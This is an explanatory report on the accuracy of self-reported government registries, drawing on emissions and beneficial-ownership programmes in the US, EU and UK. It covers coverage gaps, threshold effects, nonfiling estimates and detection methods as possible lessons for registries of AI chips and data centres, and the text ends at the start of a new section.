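# How accurate are registries that companies fill in themselves? Evidence from emissions and ownership reporting, and what it implies for AI chips and data centres

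## What a self-reporting registry is and how it can be wrong

A self-reporting registry is an official record that companies are legally required to fill in themselves. Income tax works similarly, since people report their own earnings and the tax office checks some of the returns. Governments use such registries to track how much carbon dioxide a cement works emits, how much toxic waste a factory buries, and which people own a company. A government could also set one up for AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models, and for the data centres that house them. Researchers and auditors have measured errors in existing registries, which gives some evidence of how far a registry of chips and data centres could be trusted.

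### Why governments leave the reporting to companies

Companies already hold the facts a registry asks for. A power station has its fuel invoices and meter readings, and a company's directors usually know who controls the votes. Inspectors would have to ask each filer for the same papers, and some US registries have thousands of filers, while one expected tens of millions.

Letting companies estimate lowers the cost of reporting but can make a registry less accurate. The laws behind the US registry of toxic chemicals require factories to report but not to measure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *TRI Data Quality Process*. A factory without readily available measurements makes "reasonable estimates" instead.

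When EPA wrote its rules on greenhouse gases, it considered third-party verification, in which a private firm, usually chosen and paid by the reporting company, checks the report. It decided instead to let companies certify their own figures and to check those figures itself. EPA argued that this gives more assurance of accuracy and impartiality than self-certification alone and has several advantages over third-party verification for a federal programme. The EU, by contrast, made verifiers compulsory in its carbon market. In both systems, the person who knows the true figure works for a company that may benefit from reporting a different one.

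### Five programmes

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program collects yearly figures from large industrial sites and from suppliers of fuel and industrial gases. *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (Lucus, 2026) gives the general reporting threshold as 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect) a year. A site must report if it emits at least that much, a supplier if its products would release that much once burned, and an underground injection site if it receives that much carbon dioxide. EPA checks every report electronically. More than 8,000 emitters and suppliers have reported, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), though the agency has proposed to end the requirement for 46 of the 47 source categories.

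Operators of industrial installations, airlines and shipping companies in the EU Emissions Trading System must report their emissions each year. They must then surrender one allowance, a tradable permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, for each tonne, so reporting higher emissions costs them more. Installations most commonly fall under the system because they burn fuel in plant with a capacity above 20 megawatts, according to the European Commission's guide *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022). According to the Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, operators have until 31 March to send the national authority a report approved by an accredited verifier, and until 30 September to surrender the allowances. Small aircraft operators can avoid the verifier by submitting a report that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, generates for them.

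Under the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a site with at least ten full-time-equivalent employees in a listed industry, such as mining or power generation, files a form for every listed chemical that it makes, processes or uses above a set quantity. Federal sites report regardless of industry, according to J. J. Keller, a US compliance firm. The site sends the form to EPA and the state by 1 July, recording how much of the chemical it released, recycled, treated or burned for energy. More than 21,000 sites filed for 2023, and EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* puts the waste they managed at 34.6 billion pounds, a tenth of which was disposed of or otherwise released. EPA reviews the forms and contacts some sites whose figures look odd.

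Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies, keeps the register of people with significant control (PSCs). PSC is the UK legal term for a beneficial owner who must appear on the register. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. According to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a PSC is anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or influences key decisions in some other way. A company with no PSC must file a statement giving the reason. Companies House is now phasing in identity checks on the people named.

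The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to fight money laundering and other crime through anonymous shell companies, asked much the same of companies in the US. From January 2024, companies had to name their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). The US test is ownership of 25% or more, or substantial control. Four partners with exactly a quarter each would all count under this test, but none would count in the UK on shareholding alone. The act did not provide for third-party verification, and FinCEN kept the database closed to the public. FinCEN expected more than 32 million entities to report under the original rule, and about 20,000 after it exempted companies formed in the US (Mayer Brown, *End Of The Road*, 2025). The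 exemption became permanent in August 2026.

### From legal duty to published record

A company first decides for itself whether it has a duty to report. The European Commission tells operators who conclude that they do not, "you have no obligations and you can stop reading here". An operator who is wrong about this files no form for anyone to query.

A company that accepts that it must report then decides which equipment to include and how to calculate its emissions. EU operators write these decisions into a monitoring plan, which the authority must approve before the year starts. US sites have more freedom. According to EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification*, they can generally choose among several prescribed methods and switch between or within years, as long as they meet the conditions of the method they use. For burned fuel, the usual EU calculation multiplies the quantity of fuel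 by its energy content, an emission factor (an assumed amount of pollution per unit of fuel or equipment, used in place of measurement), and a factor for how completely the carbon burns.

Next the company enters its figures in an online form. The US greenhouse gas form runs automatic checks, which EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) compares to the warnings in tax software. Some checks, such as those for empty fields, prevent submission until the reporter deals with the problem. Most only give a warning, and the reporter can submit without resolving it. The reporter then certifies that the contents are true, accurate and complete.

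EPA runs a second and more complex set of checks after submission. Some are arithmetic, such as whether a year's operating hours exceed 8,784 (the number in a leap year) or whether the four quarters add up to the annual total. Others compare a site with similar sites, with its own figures from the year before, or with data it gave to another body such as the Department of Energy. Staff review each flag by hand. If they suspect an error, the reporter either explains why the figure is right or corrects it and files again. In the EU, the verifier checks the report before it reaches the authority, which can then accept the report or set its own emissions figure.

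The last step is publication, although EPA withholds data that qualify as confidential. Publication can begin before the checks are finished. EPA releases preliminary TRI data in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline. According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, quality checks continue from then until October, when the complete dataset appears.

### Five kinds of error

A registry may be missing an entity altogether. If the entity was required to report, its failure to submit anything is called nonfiling. Some absences are lawful, because reporting thresholds exclude small entities. EPA warns users of its Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) that other facilities in their area may be releasing toxic chemicals without having been required to report, or without having filed yet. Checking the contents of submitted forms cannot reveal a missing entity, so EPA contacts sites that filed the previous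 year and then stopped, and looks for sites that report to other programmes but not to TRI. Neither search would find a factory that has never reported to any programme.

A company can also file a report but draw its boundary in the wrong place. For example, it might forget a backup boiler. If two firms share a plant, each might leave it to the other, or both might report it, so that the registry counts it twice. Even with the right boundary, the measurements can be wrong because a fuel meter reads low, an emission factor does not suit the fuel, or an estimate is poor.

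A false statement differs from a mistake because the filer knows the right answer and reports a different one. It can concern any of the matters above; for example, a company can forget to report a boiler or leave it out deliberately.

Finally, an entry can be right on the day of filing and wrong later. This is a bigger problem for ownership registers than for emissions registers, because an emissions report describes a year that has ended, while a company's owner can change the day after it files. Foreign owners who hold a FinCEN identifier, a number that stands in for personal details on filings, have 30 days to update it after a change, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*. The record can therefore be wrong for a month even when the filer follows the rules.

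### Mistakes, lies and bias

Misreporting means filing a wrong report, by mistake or on purpose, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the figure alone. One of EPA's checks on TRI forms, for example, looks for sites that report identical releases two years in a row. Such a site may have copied last year's form to save time, may be concealing an increase, or may have a process that really is that steady. Software warnings and follow-up calls fix many honest mistakes, because the filer wants to get the figure right, but a filer who intends to deceive can prepare an answer to the call.

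If a site understates every figure by 5% every year, its quarters still add up to its annual total, its figures change smoothly from year to year, and they stay close to those of its peers. Of the checks EPA describes, only the comparison with outside data has much chance of catching the understatement, and only if the site has not understated the outside figure too.

Random errors in individual reports partly cancel in a registry's total, because some are too high and others too low. If 100 plants of equal size each report with an independent random error of typically 10%, the typical error in their sum is 10% divided by the square root of 100, or 1%. Errors cancel less when one reporter dominates. If a single plant produces half the emissions and the other 99 share the rest, the typical error in the sum is about 5%. Bias, an error in the same direction across reporters, does not cancel.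 If all 100 plants report 5% low, the total is 5% low, and it stays 5% low if another thousand such plants are added.

Deliberately false reports are nearly always biased in the direction that benefits the company. In a carbon market, for example, a company needs one fewer allowance for every tonne it leaves out. Honest reports can be biased too. If a regulator publishes an emission factor that is too low, every site that uses it correctly will report too little. Companies in the United States can lawfully choose among methods, which also leads to underreporting if they tend to pick whichever gives the smaller number. The bias in a registry therefore doesn't show how much of the reporting is dishonest.

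### How the errors combine

For any registry that adds up a quantity, let T be the true total, F the true amount belonging to the entities that filed, and R the amount those entities reported. Then

R / T = (F / T) × (R / F)

The F cancels, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. F / T is the registry's coverage, the share of the true total held by entities that filed. R / F is the average ratio of reported to true among filers. In words:

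registry total / true total = coverage × average ratio of reported to true among filers

Suppose companies emit 1,000 tonnes in total, and those that file reports emit 900 of them, so coverage is 90%. If the filers under-report by 5%, they declare 855 tonnes. The registry total is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the true total. Companies that don't file reduce the first factor, and errors in filed reports change the second.

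The average has to weight each filer by its true amount. In another invented example, one filer emits 800 tonnes and reports all of them, while another emits 100 and reports 50. The simple average of their ratios is 75%, but together they report 850 of 900 tonnes, or 94%. A survey that finds many small firms misreporting badly may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the total.

Errors in the two factors can also cancel out. If a registry covers 90% of emissions and filers overstate theirs by about 11% on average, the total will be correct. Agreement with an outside estimate of the total is therefore weak evidence that individual entries are accurate.

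Reporting thresholds limit a registry's coverage even when every company follows the rules. When EPA finalised its greenhouse gas reporting programme in 2009, it estimated that about 10,000 facilities would have to report and that they would account for about 85% of US emissions (Jones Day, *U.S. EPA Announces Final Rules for Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, 2009). Coverage would be lower if some of them failed to report. If, hypothetically, firms responsible for 5% of the covered emissions didn't file, coverage would fall to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%.

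A version of the identity also works for ownership registers, using counts of companies instead of tonnes. The share of companies with a correct record equals the share that filed times the share of filed entries that are correct today. If 95% of companies file and 80% of their entries are correct, again with invented figures, the register is right about 76% of companies. Errors in names do not cancel as errors in tonnes can, because one company naming the wrong owner does not offset another doing the same.

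## Who counts as one reporter: facility, installation and control

The effect of a reporting threshold depends on what the law applies it to. A regulator could apply a 25,000-tonne threshold to each chimney, site or company, and each choice would leave out different emitters.

### One site under one owner

The general US definition of a facility, in EPA's *Section 98.6 of Subpart A*, covers any property, plant, building or stationary equipment that emits or may emit a greenhouse gas, provided it is all on contiguous or adjacent land and "under common ownership or common control". Parcels meet the land condition if they touch or are "separated solely by a public roadway or other public right-of-way". EPA therefore tells reporters that a hospital with four buildings on adjacent plots is one facility.

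EPA applies the 25,000-tonne threshold to each facility separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company owns two plants in different towns and each emits 15,000 tonnes a year. Neither plant reaches the threshold, so neither reports, and the registry omits all 30,000 tonnes. The company would have to report them if the threshold applied to whole companies, or if the plants were next door to each other, because they would then form one facility. If two unrelated firms owned the neighbouring plants, there would be two facilities and neither would report, although total emissions would be the same.

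Under the *General Provision* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, facilities in certain industries must report even if they fall below the 25,000-tonne threshold. Sites that burn fuel but have no other reason to report must do so only if they meet that threshold and their boilers and engines can together burn at least 30 million British thermal units an hour, or about 9 megawatts.

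An owner has to estimate a site's emissions to know whether they exceed the reporting threshold. For fuel burned in boilers and similar equipment, the regulations allow any of four calculation methods for this estimate. If one method gives 24,600 tonnes and another gives 25,300, the owner can rely on the lower figure and not file.

Leaving the programme is harder than staying out of it. A facility that has started to report must continue until its emissions have been under 25,000 tonnes a year for five years in a row, or under 15,000 for three. It must then explain the reduction to EPA.

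### A whole oil basin as one facility

The general definition suits oil and gas producers poorly, because a company may run hundreds of wells scattered over a region, each on its own small plot and emitting far less than 25,000 tonnes. Under EPA's special definition for these companies, in eCFR's *Definitions*, all of a producer's equipment on or associated with its well pads counts as one facility if it is "located in a single hydrocarbon basin", meaning a geological province on a standard map. All the transmission pipeline that one owner operates in the United States also counts as one facility, as does the network that a local gas distributor operates within one state.

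EPA also considered applying the threshold to each oil or gas field, a much smaller area than a basin. In the economic analysis for its 2010 rule, EPA estimated how many reports each option would bring in and what share of onshore production emissions those reports would cover.

| Unit | Threshold (tonnes a year) | Reports | Share of onshore production emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 1,000 | 22,459 | 83% |
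| Field | 10,000 | 2,549 | 65% |
| Field | 25,000 | 1,157 | 57% |
| Field | 100,000 | 306 | 42% |
| Basin | 25,000 | 981 | 85% |

Changing only the reporting unit from field to basin, at the same threshold, raised estimated coverage from 57% to 85% and cut the number of reports. To reach similar coverage by field, EPA would have had to lower the threshold to 1,000 tonnes and handle about 23 times as many reports. These figures were modelled before any producer had filed, so they are weaker evidence than a count of actual reports, but the gap is large.

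Lowering the threshold raises reporting costs. For the whole oil and gas sector, EPA estimated that cutting it from 25,000 tonnes to 1,000 would raise coverage from 85% to 99%. The number of reporting facilities would grow from 2,786 to 12,622, and the industry's first-year costs would rise from $43 million to $136 million in 2006 dollars.

EPA (2013) said it chose the basin because producers already knew the boundaries and the approach covered most of the emissions. Many in the industry had called the definition unworkable, according to the US law firm Spilman Thomas & Battle. The Nebraska Farm Bureau Federation asked EPA not to group separated livestock operations that share an owner, in comments that the agency published with its replies.

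A large reporting unit also hides detail. A basin can cross a state line, and a company's single total for all its wells there does not show which ones leak.

### The EU installation

The EU defines an installation as a "stationary technical unit" that carries out a listed activity, together with any directly associated activities that have a technical connection to it and could affect emissions. The 20-megawatt threshold for plants that burn fuel applies to rated thermal input, the maximum rate at which the equipment is designed to take in fuel energy.

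Thresholds based on capacity and on tonnes emitted cover different sites. A gas boiler of just over 20 megawatts that ran at full power all year would emit about 35,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At half that use it would emit about 18,000, and the EU system would still cover it but the US one would not. Diesel generators with a combined input of 25 megawatts that run for ten hours a year emit under 70 tonnes, yet they exceed the EU threshold, and the site must report unless its government exempts it. However, an inspector can check capacity from the equipment's specifications, whereas checking a claim to be under 25,000 tonnes means redoing the site's emissions calculation.

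Operators also need to know which units to add together. The European Union's *Annex I* (2003) required operators to add up the capacities of similar activities in the same installation or on the same site. The European Union's later text adds up all the fuel-burning units in an installation, except those under 3 megawatts and those that burn only biomass. An installation with one 15-megawatt boiler and six 2.9-megawatt heaters totals 32.4 megawatts, but only the boiler's 15 count, which is too few for the installation to be covered. If each heater were rated at 3 megawatts, the count would be 33 and the installation would be covered.

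The 2003 text caused a larger problem because it did not make clear what counted as a "combustion installation". Because it listed these under the heading "Energy activities", some governments concluded that only plants producing electricity, heat or steam were covered. Others included any large burner, whatever its purpose, such as the furnaces and crackers (which break oil products into lighter chemicals) in a chemical works. When trading began in 2005, a cracker could need allowances in one member state while an identical one across the border did not.

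The European Commission pressed governments to interpret the entry the same way in its guidance for the second trading period, which began in 2008, and asked them to include large furnaces, crackers and flares. EU legislators then rewrote the entry. From 2013 it covered burning fuels in installations above 20 megawatts, whatever the operator does with the energy. The new text also lists units that can count, from boilers and turbines to kilns, dryers and flares. The wider definition added existing emissions to the registry, so a rise in its total at that point does not necessarily mean that anybody emitted more.

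Some variation remains by design, so two identical small plants can have different duties in different countries. Under the European Union's *Exclusion of small installations subject to equivalent measures*, a member state may leave out an installation that has reported less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the three previous years. The installation must also face other measures that cut emissions by an equivalent amount and, if it burns fuel, have a capacity below 35 megawatts.

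### Owner, operator and tenant

US reporting duties fall on "owners and operators", so several companies could be responsible for one site. But each facility must have "one and only one designated representative" to submit its report, according to EPA's *How do I define a facility under subpart W*. If the owner and operator are different companies, they have to agree on that person.

A site may count as more than one facility if separate companies own separate equipment on it. EPA's *What is the definition of facility as it relates to mines* covers an underground coal mine where another company owns and runs equipment that turns the mine's methane into energy. If neither company controls the other, EPA counts two facilities, and each company tests only its own emissions against the rules, not the whole site's. By the same reasoning, a boiler that a tenant owns and runs on a landlord's industrial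 estate would be a separate facility. A landlord who heats every building from a central boiler would report that boiler. Data centres raise the same difficulty, because tenants often own the servers in a landlord's building.

Under the oil and gas definition of a facility, a producer can't divide a site by contracting out part of the work. The definition includes "leased, rented, or contracted activities", so a producer that hires a contractor's compressors must still count their emissions. The operator is whoever holds the drilling permit or, if there is none, the operating permit. If the wells need neither, it is whoever pays the business income taxes. A regulator can look up permits and tax returns, but "control" may depend on a private contract.

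In the EU, an installation's operator must report, meaning the person who operates or controls it. National law can also assign that role to whoever has decisive economic power over how the installation runs. A company that owns an installation but has handed over its operation may therefore not have to report.

### Owning a company through another company

Ownership registers involve a similar choice. The UK and US 25% tests do not by themselves settle how to treat a person who owns one company that owns part of another.

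If a person owns 60% of company A, which owns 40% of company B, a multiplication rule gives the person a 24% share of B (0.60 × 0.40). That is below the threshold in both tests, so company B would not name the person on shareholding alone.

UK law instead treats a person with a majority stake in A as holding all of A's shares in B, which here means 40%, so the person passes the 25% test. Multiplying the stakes gives the person's share of B's profits, while the UK rule comes closer to measuring power, since a person with 60% of the votes in A can normally decide how A votes its shares in B.

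Even if a person passes the test, B's own entry may not name them. If A is a UK company that must register its own owners, B names A, and a reader has to look up A to find the person. If A is a foreign company with no such duty, B must name the person directly.

The UK rule can also miss people whom multiplying the stakes would catch. If two people each own exactly half of A, and A owns all of B, multiplication gives each of them 50% of B. But neither has a majority stake in A, so neither counts as holding B's shares under the majority-stake test. Other UK tests, for joint arrangements and for influence, may still catch them, but these depend on facts that a share register does not contain.

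Influence is the hardest test to apply. Companies House gives the example of a relative who has stopped running a family business but still approves its major financial decisions. Two honest companies in that position could easily give different answers. The test's vagueness also makes a deliberately false entry harder to prove.

The US rule also creates a gap in the register, because the foreign companies that must still report do not have to name owners who are US persons (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). If an American owns 60% of such a company and a Canadian owns 40%, the company complies by naming only the Canadian, which leaves the majority owner out of the register.

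### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives a company that dislikes reporting a reason to stay under it, whether by emitting less, dividing its business into smaller units, or choosing a lower estimate. EPA's coverage figures of 57% and 85% do not account for these responses, because they show only what a threshold would cover among producers as they were.

Lawmakers have written some rules against splitting. When it hands out free allowances, the EU recognises a split installation only if each new part has its own permit and a different operator. UK law adds together the shares of people who have agreed to use their rights jointly, so two allies with 20% each both count as holding 40%. Since EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010), US reporters have had to name their US parent companies and give the percentage that each owns. An analyst can use those names to add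 up a company's facilities, but only the ones that file, so the company with two 15,000-tonne plants would still be missing.

Clustering just below a threshold, which economists call bunching, can be measured with data from both sides of it. Suppose the threshold is 25,000 tonnes, and a complete list shows 40 plants in every 1,000-tonne band from 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes, except for 60 in the band just below 25,000 and 20 in the band just above. About 20 plants have probably moved from the higher band to the lower one. In France, many labour-law obligations begin at 50 employees, and economists have found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

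This is hard to detect from a registry alone, because most plants that stay below the threshold never appear in it. In the invented example, the registry would show only the 20 plants just above the line, and an analyst would have to guess that there should have been 40. The US exit rule helps a little by keeping some plants in the data after they fall below 25,000 tonnes, but plants that used to be larger may not resemble those that were always small. Even a complete list would not show whether the other 20 plants had really cut their emissions or had only reported less. Checking that takes evidence from outside the reports, such as fuel purchases.

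## Companies that never file, and how to estimate their number

A company that never files leaves no entry to check, so every entry in a registry could pass its checks even if a third of the companies required to file were missing. To count the missing companies, the regulator needs a source outside the registry that shows how many should have filed.

Regulators often don't have a complete list of the firms they regulate. *The Role of Information in Policy Implementation* (Andarge, 2020) explains that identifying every firm is hard when there are many, and that the list goes out of date when firms open and close quickly. Regulators therefore rely partly on firms to identify themselves, for instance by applying for a permit. Some firms have a reason not to, because a regulator will not inspect or fine a firm it doesn't know about.

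### Matching the registry against another list

The cheapest method is to compare the registry with a list kept for another purpose, such as tax records, pollution permits or electricity accounts. The regulator picks out the firms on that list that seem to have a duty to report and looks for each one in the registry, by identification number if both lists use the same one, and otherwise by name and address. The firms it cannot find are suspected nonfilers. Staff have to contact them, because some will have a lawful reason for being absent.

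In an invented example, 600 factories with air permits look large enough to have to report, and 420 of them appear in the registry. If the other 180 all failed to file, the nonfiling rate is 30%. Staff write to all 180 and learn that 50 did not have to report and 30 had filed under a parent company's name. That leaves 100 nonfilers among the 550 factories that had to report, a rate of 18% rather than 30%.

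The 18% applies only to factories with air permits. Factories that also ignored the permit rules are on neither list, and they may well be more likely not to file. A list of electricity customers would include most of them, since it is hard to run a factory without power, but it would not show which ones handle toxic chemicals. Lists that are harder to avoid tend to contain less of the information needed to tell who must report.

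### Inspecting a random sample

Random inspections can help estimate how many companies never file. Suppose a region has 3,000 factories, and inspectors visit 200 chosen at random. They find that 80 of the 200 must report and that 24 of those 80 have not filed, so the nonfiling rate is about 30%. Scaled up to the region, about 1,200 factories must report and about 360 of them have not.

With only 80 relevant factories in the sample, the 30% could be off by about ten percentage points either way through chance alone. Halving that margin takes four times as many visits. It is usually better to visit all the largest factories and a random selection of the rest, because one large nonfiler can affect the registry's total more than hundreds of small ones.

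To estimate how many companies never file, inspectors have to visit factories chosen at random. If they go where they expect trouble, they will find more nonfilers per visit, but they cannot apply that rate to the factories they skipped. They need a list of factories to draw from, although it need not show which ones must report. If no such list exists, they can choose small areas of the map at random and visit every site in them. They will still miss some nonfilers, for example where a factory has hidden its chemical purchases, so the estimate will be too low.

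Inspectors also need a legal right to enter a site. The law behind the US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) gave EPA no explicit power to inspect, so EPA relied on powers from other environmental laws. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked Congress to add the power, but according to GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), nobody introduced a bill to do so.

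### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in the wild. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then make a second catch and check what share has tags. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the tagged fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

To apply this to a registry, let n1 be the number of firms that filed, n2 the number on a second list, m the number on both, and N the unknown number of firms that should have filed. If the second list is a fair sample of all the firms, the share of it that filed (m / n2) should be close to the share of all firms that filed (n1 / N). Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

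N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose 800 firms filed, 500 firms are on the second list, and 300 are on both. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 800 × 500 / 300, or about 1,333 firms, so the registry holds 60% of them. Matching alone would find only the 200 firms on the second list that had not filed. The two lists together name 1,000 different firms, so capture-recapture also estimates that about 333 are missing from both.

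The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a firm on the registry is as likely to be on the second list as a firm that isn't. This is often false, because large, well-known companies with legal departments tend to be on every list and small workshops tend to be on none. The overlap m is then too big, so N comes out too small and the registry looks more complete than it is.

The size of the error becomes clear if the same firms are split into large and small:

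| | Filed | On second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 500 | 300 | 250 | 600 |
| Small firms | 300 | 200 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Both groups added | 800 | 500 | 300 | 1,800 |

The two lists have the same totals as before, but estimating each size group separately gives 1,800 firms instead of 1,333, so the registry holds 44% of them rather than 60%. Ignoring firm size lowered the estimate by 467 firms, much more than the random error, which is about 75 firms either way on the estimate of 1,333 by the usual formula.

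Splitting firms by size helps only with differences the analyst can see. If another 500 firms deliberately stay off both lists, the list sizes (n1 and n2) and the overlap (m) do not change, so the estimate does not change either. With a third list, the analyst can detect some of the dependence between the other two, but cannot tell how many firms avoid all three. Where the same firms are likely to be on every list, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

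Other errors make N too large. Firms in a state reporting scheme might wrongly believe that it replaces the federal one, so the lists would overlap less than independent lists do. If spelling differences cause clerks to miss 30 of the 300 firms that are on both lists, the formula gives 1,481 firms instead of 1,333.

### Missing factories in the Toxics Release Inventory

Factories first reported to the TRI for 1987. For 1988, 19,762 plants filed, and EPA estimated in its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) that up to a third of the plants required to report had not. EPA and the states had estimated that at least 10,000 of about 30,000 facilities were missing. GAO used data from 39 states to estimate that at least 36% had failed to report for 1988, a figure Peach (1991) presented to a Senate subcommittee in *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*.

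These figures are consistent with each other. If 19,762 plants were 64% of the total, the total would be about 30,900 and 11,100 would be missing. But the figures are not independent, because GAO worked from state data and the states also contributed to the estimate of 10,000. Peach's testimony does not explain how the states counted nonfilers. Some states put their own nonfiling rates well above 50%, and differences in method could account for part of the variation between states. The estimates also describe the programme's second year, so they are weak evidence about its nonfiling rate today.

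The share of toxic waste that went unreported was probably much smaller than 36%. Brehm and Hamilton's *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (1996) found that violators in Minnesota tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts. If, hypothetically, each missing plant handled a tenth as much waste as the average plant that filed, the registry would have missed 36% of the plants but only about 5% of the waste.

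That conclusion depends on the largest plants having filed. According to EPA, 50 facilities accounted for 36% of all the releases and transfers reported for 1988, so each of them reported, on average, about as much as 220 of the other facilities. An estimate of how many plants are missing cannot show whether any of them is that large, so a regulator would do well to check the biggest plants one by one.

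A plant can also file for some of its chemicals and leave out others. EPA had reviewed the quality of the data at only 27 of the more than 19,000 facilities that filed, and Peach reported that some of those 27 had not submitted all the required forms. Some had been misled by trade names, which can differ from the generic names in the regulations. Matching lists of plants would not reveal these omissions, because the plants are already in the registry. The regulator would have to check each chemical at each plant, for example against suppliers' sales records.

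By March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified 403 nonfilers, about 4% of the 10,000 thought to be missing. They had issued 209 civil complaints and resolved 68. Peach said several regions were not screening adequately for plants that had failed to report. EPA later gave inspectors a strategy for finding such plants and trained them to use it, according to GAO.

### UK companies with no registered owner

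A UK company comes into existence by registering with Companies House, so Companies House already knows which companies must file and can count those that have submitted nothing about their people with significant control (PSCs). According to Global Witness, an anti-corruption campaign group, Companies House said in 2018 that around 1.5% of active companies were breaking the PSC rules and that most of these had filed no information. Many were late with the annual statement that confirms a company's details. In *Companies*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Scully (2021) put compliance at over 99%.

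Companies can also comply by stating that they have no PSC, for example because five shareholders own a fifth each and nobody else has control. Global Witness analysed the register as it stood on 1 March 2018 and found that 87% of the companies covered, or almost 3.6 million, had named at least one PSC. Another 335,010, about 8%, had stated that they had none. They did not have to provide evidence, and Companies House did not check their statements.

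Global Witness looked for signs that some companies were falsely stating that they had no person with significant control (PSC). At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% of the companies said they had no PSC, but at some of those addresses 99% said so. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 companies gave that answer. Such clusters show where to investigate, but they cannot be used to count false statements, because a formation agent could legitimately set up many similar companies.

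In March 2018, 35% of the Scottish limited partnerships on the register said they had not finished identifying their people with significant control (PSCs). This type of business had featured in money-laundering scandals. The partnerships had been required to identify their PSCs for only eight months, but inexperience is a poor explanation, because just 1% of UK companies gave the same answer six months after the register opened.

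A later count found more companies without a named owner. In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) found that 1,201,176 of 6.1 million entities, or 20%, had no individual recorded as an owner. Of these, 1,114,708 had no ownership record at all. The paper gives failure to comply, data errors, and lawfully having nobody to name as possible explanations.

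This does not contradict the minister's 99%, which measures whether companies met their filing requirements, whereas Jofre and Knobel counted entities for which the data contained an owner. Neither figure gives the number of companies that have a PSC but did not name them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Companies*, Companies House has said that it cannot reliably estimate how many people have failed to declare their ownership, because it does not know why details are missing until the company files something. The government's measures of the register's accuracy do not provide this estimate either. Lloyd (2026), in *Companies House*, lists three: up-to-date confirmation statements, verified identities, and corrections or removals, with more in development.

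Staff could roughly estimate how many companies wrongly claim to have no PSC by taking a random sample of 1,000 that make the claim and checking their shareholder records for anybody with more than 25%. If 100 of them had such a shareholder, that would suggest about 33,500 false or mistaken statements among the 335,010. The true number would be higher, because shareholder records do not reveal people who control a company through influence or through somebody else's name.

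A few missing owners could matter more in an ownership register than a few missing filers in the TRI. A small workshop that does not report would probably add little to the waste total, but a company set up to launder money may have the owner that the police most need to find. Even if 99% of companies comply, the register could still be missing many of these owners.

### Ignorant or evasive

Some nonfilers do not know that the rules apply to them, and others know but hope nobody will notice. Brehm and Hamilton tried to tell which was more common among Minnesota facilities covered by the TRI in 1991. They could not tell from enforcement records alone, since a facility with no recorded violation may have complied or may have escaped notice. They therefore jointly estimated whether the rules covered a facility, whether it broke them, and whether the authorities detected the violation.

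Characteristics linked to ignorance of the rules explained violations better than characteristics linked to evasion. This evidence comes from one state in one year, and it is indirect because nobody observed what the managers knew. Small size could point to either explanation, because a small firm is less likely to employ somebody who keeps track of regulations, but it may also expect that no inspector will ever come. Still, the finding fits Peach's account of plants confused by trade names.

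If nonfilers don't know they have to report, a letter explaining the duty should bring many of them in. Simpler rules should help too, particularly a plain test of who must report and a list of chemicals under the names that suppliers use. According to GAO, EPA introduced a simpler reporting procedure for small sources in 1994. Because nonfilers tended to release little, these measures would probably raise the number of plants in the registry much more than the recorded tonnage of releases.

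A regulator can send letters only to companies it has found by some other means. An on-screen warning reaches even fewer, since only companies that have started to file will see it, but it can still fix mistakes in the filings. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) recommends such a warning for companies that try to name a foreign company as their PSC, which the law rarely allows. It does so partly because many people don't understand the rules.

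Explaining the duty to file will not persuade a company that already knows about it. The company compares the cost of filing with the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. As of 1990, EPA had proposed penalties of just over $7 million against plants that had failed to report. Spread over 10,000 missing plants, that is about $700 each. A plant that cared only about money would have done better not to file if it expected filing to cost more than that. Simpler rules change this calculation a little by making filing cheaper, and they make it harder for an evasive company to claim confusion.

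A letter might still work on an evader by showing that the regulator knows where it is. Maryland requires farms to have nutrient management plans, and Andarge found that farms with a higher probability of being on the state's farm registry were more likely to comply. That fits the idea that farms delay when they think nobody will inspect them, although farms on the registry might also hear more about the rules. In a Norwegian experiment, however, the environmental regulator wrote to randomly chosen groups of firms to announce more frequent inspections, and the letters had no significant effect on compliance, according to Andarge's review. The regulator already knew about those firms, so the result may not apply to companies it has not yet noticed.

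A regulator could run a similar experiment on suspected nonfilers. It would randomly assign them to receive a letter explaining the rules, the same letter with an inspection date, or nothing. The extra filings from the first letter, compared with no letter, would roughly measure how many companies hadn't known the rules. Any further increase from the second letter would show how many file only when they expect an inspection.

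## Baselines supplied by the firms that gain from them: the EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007

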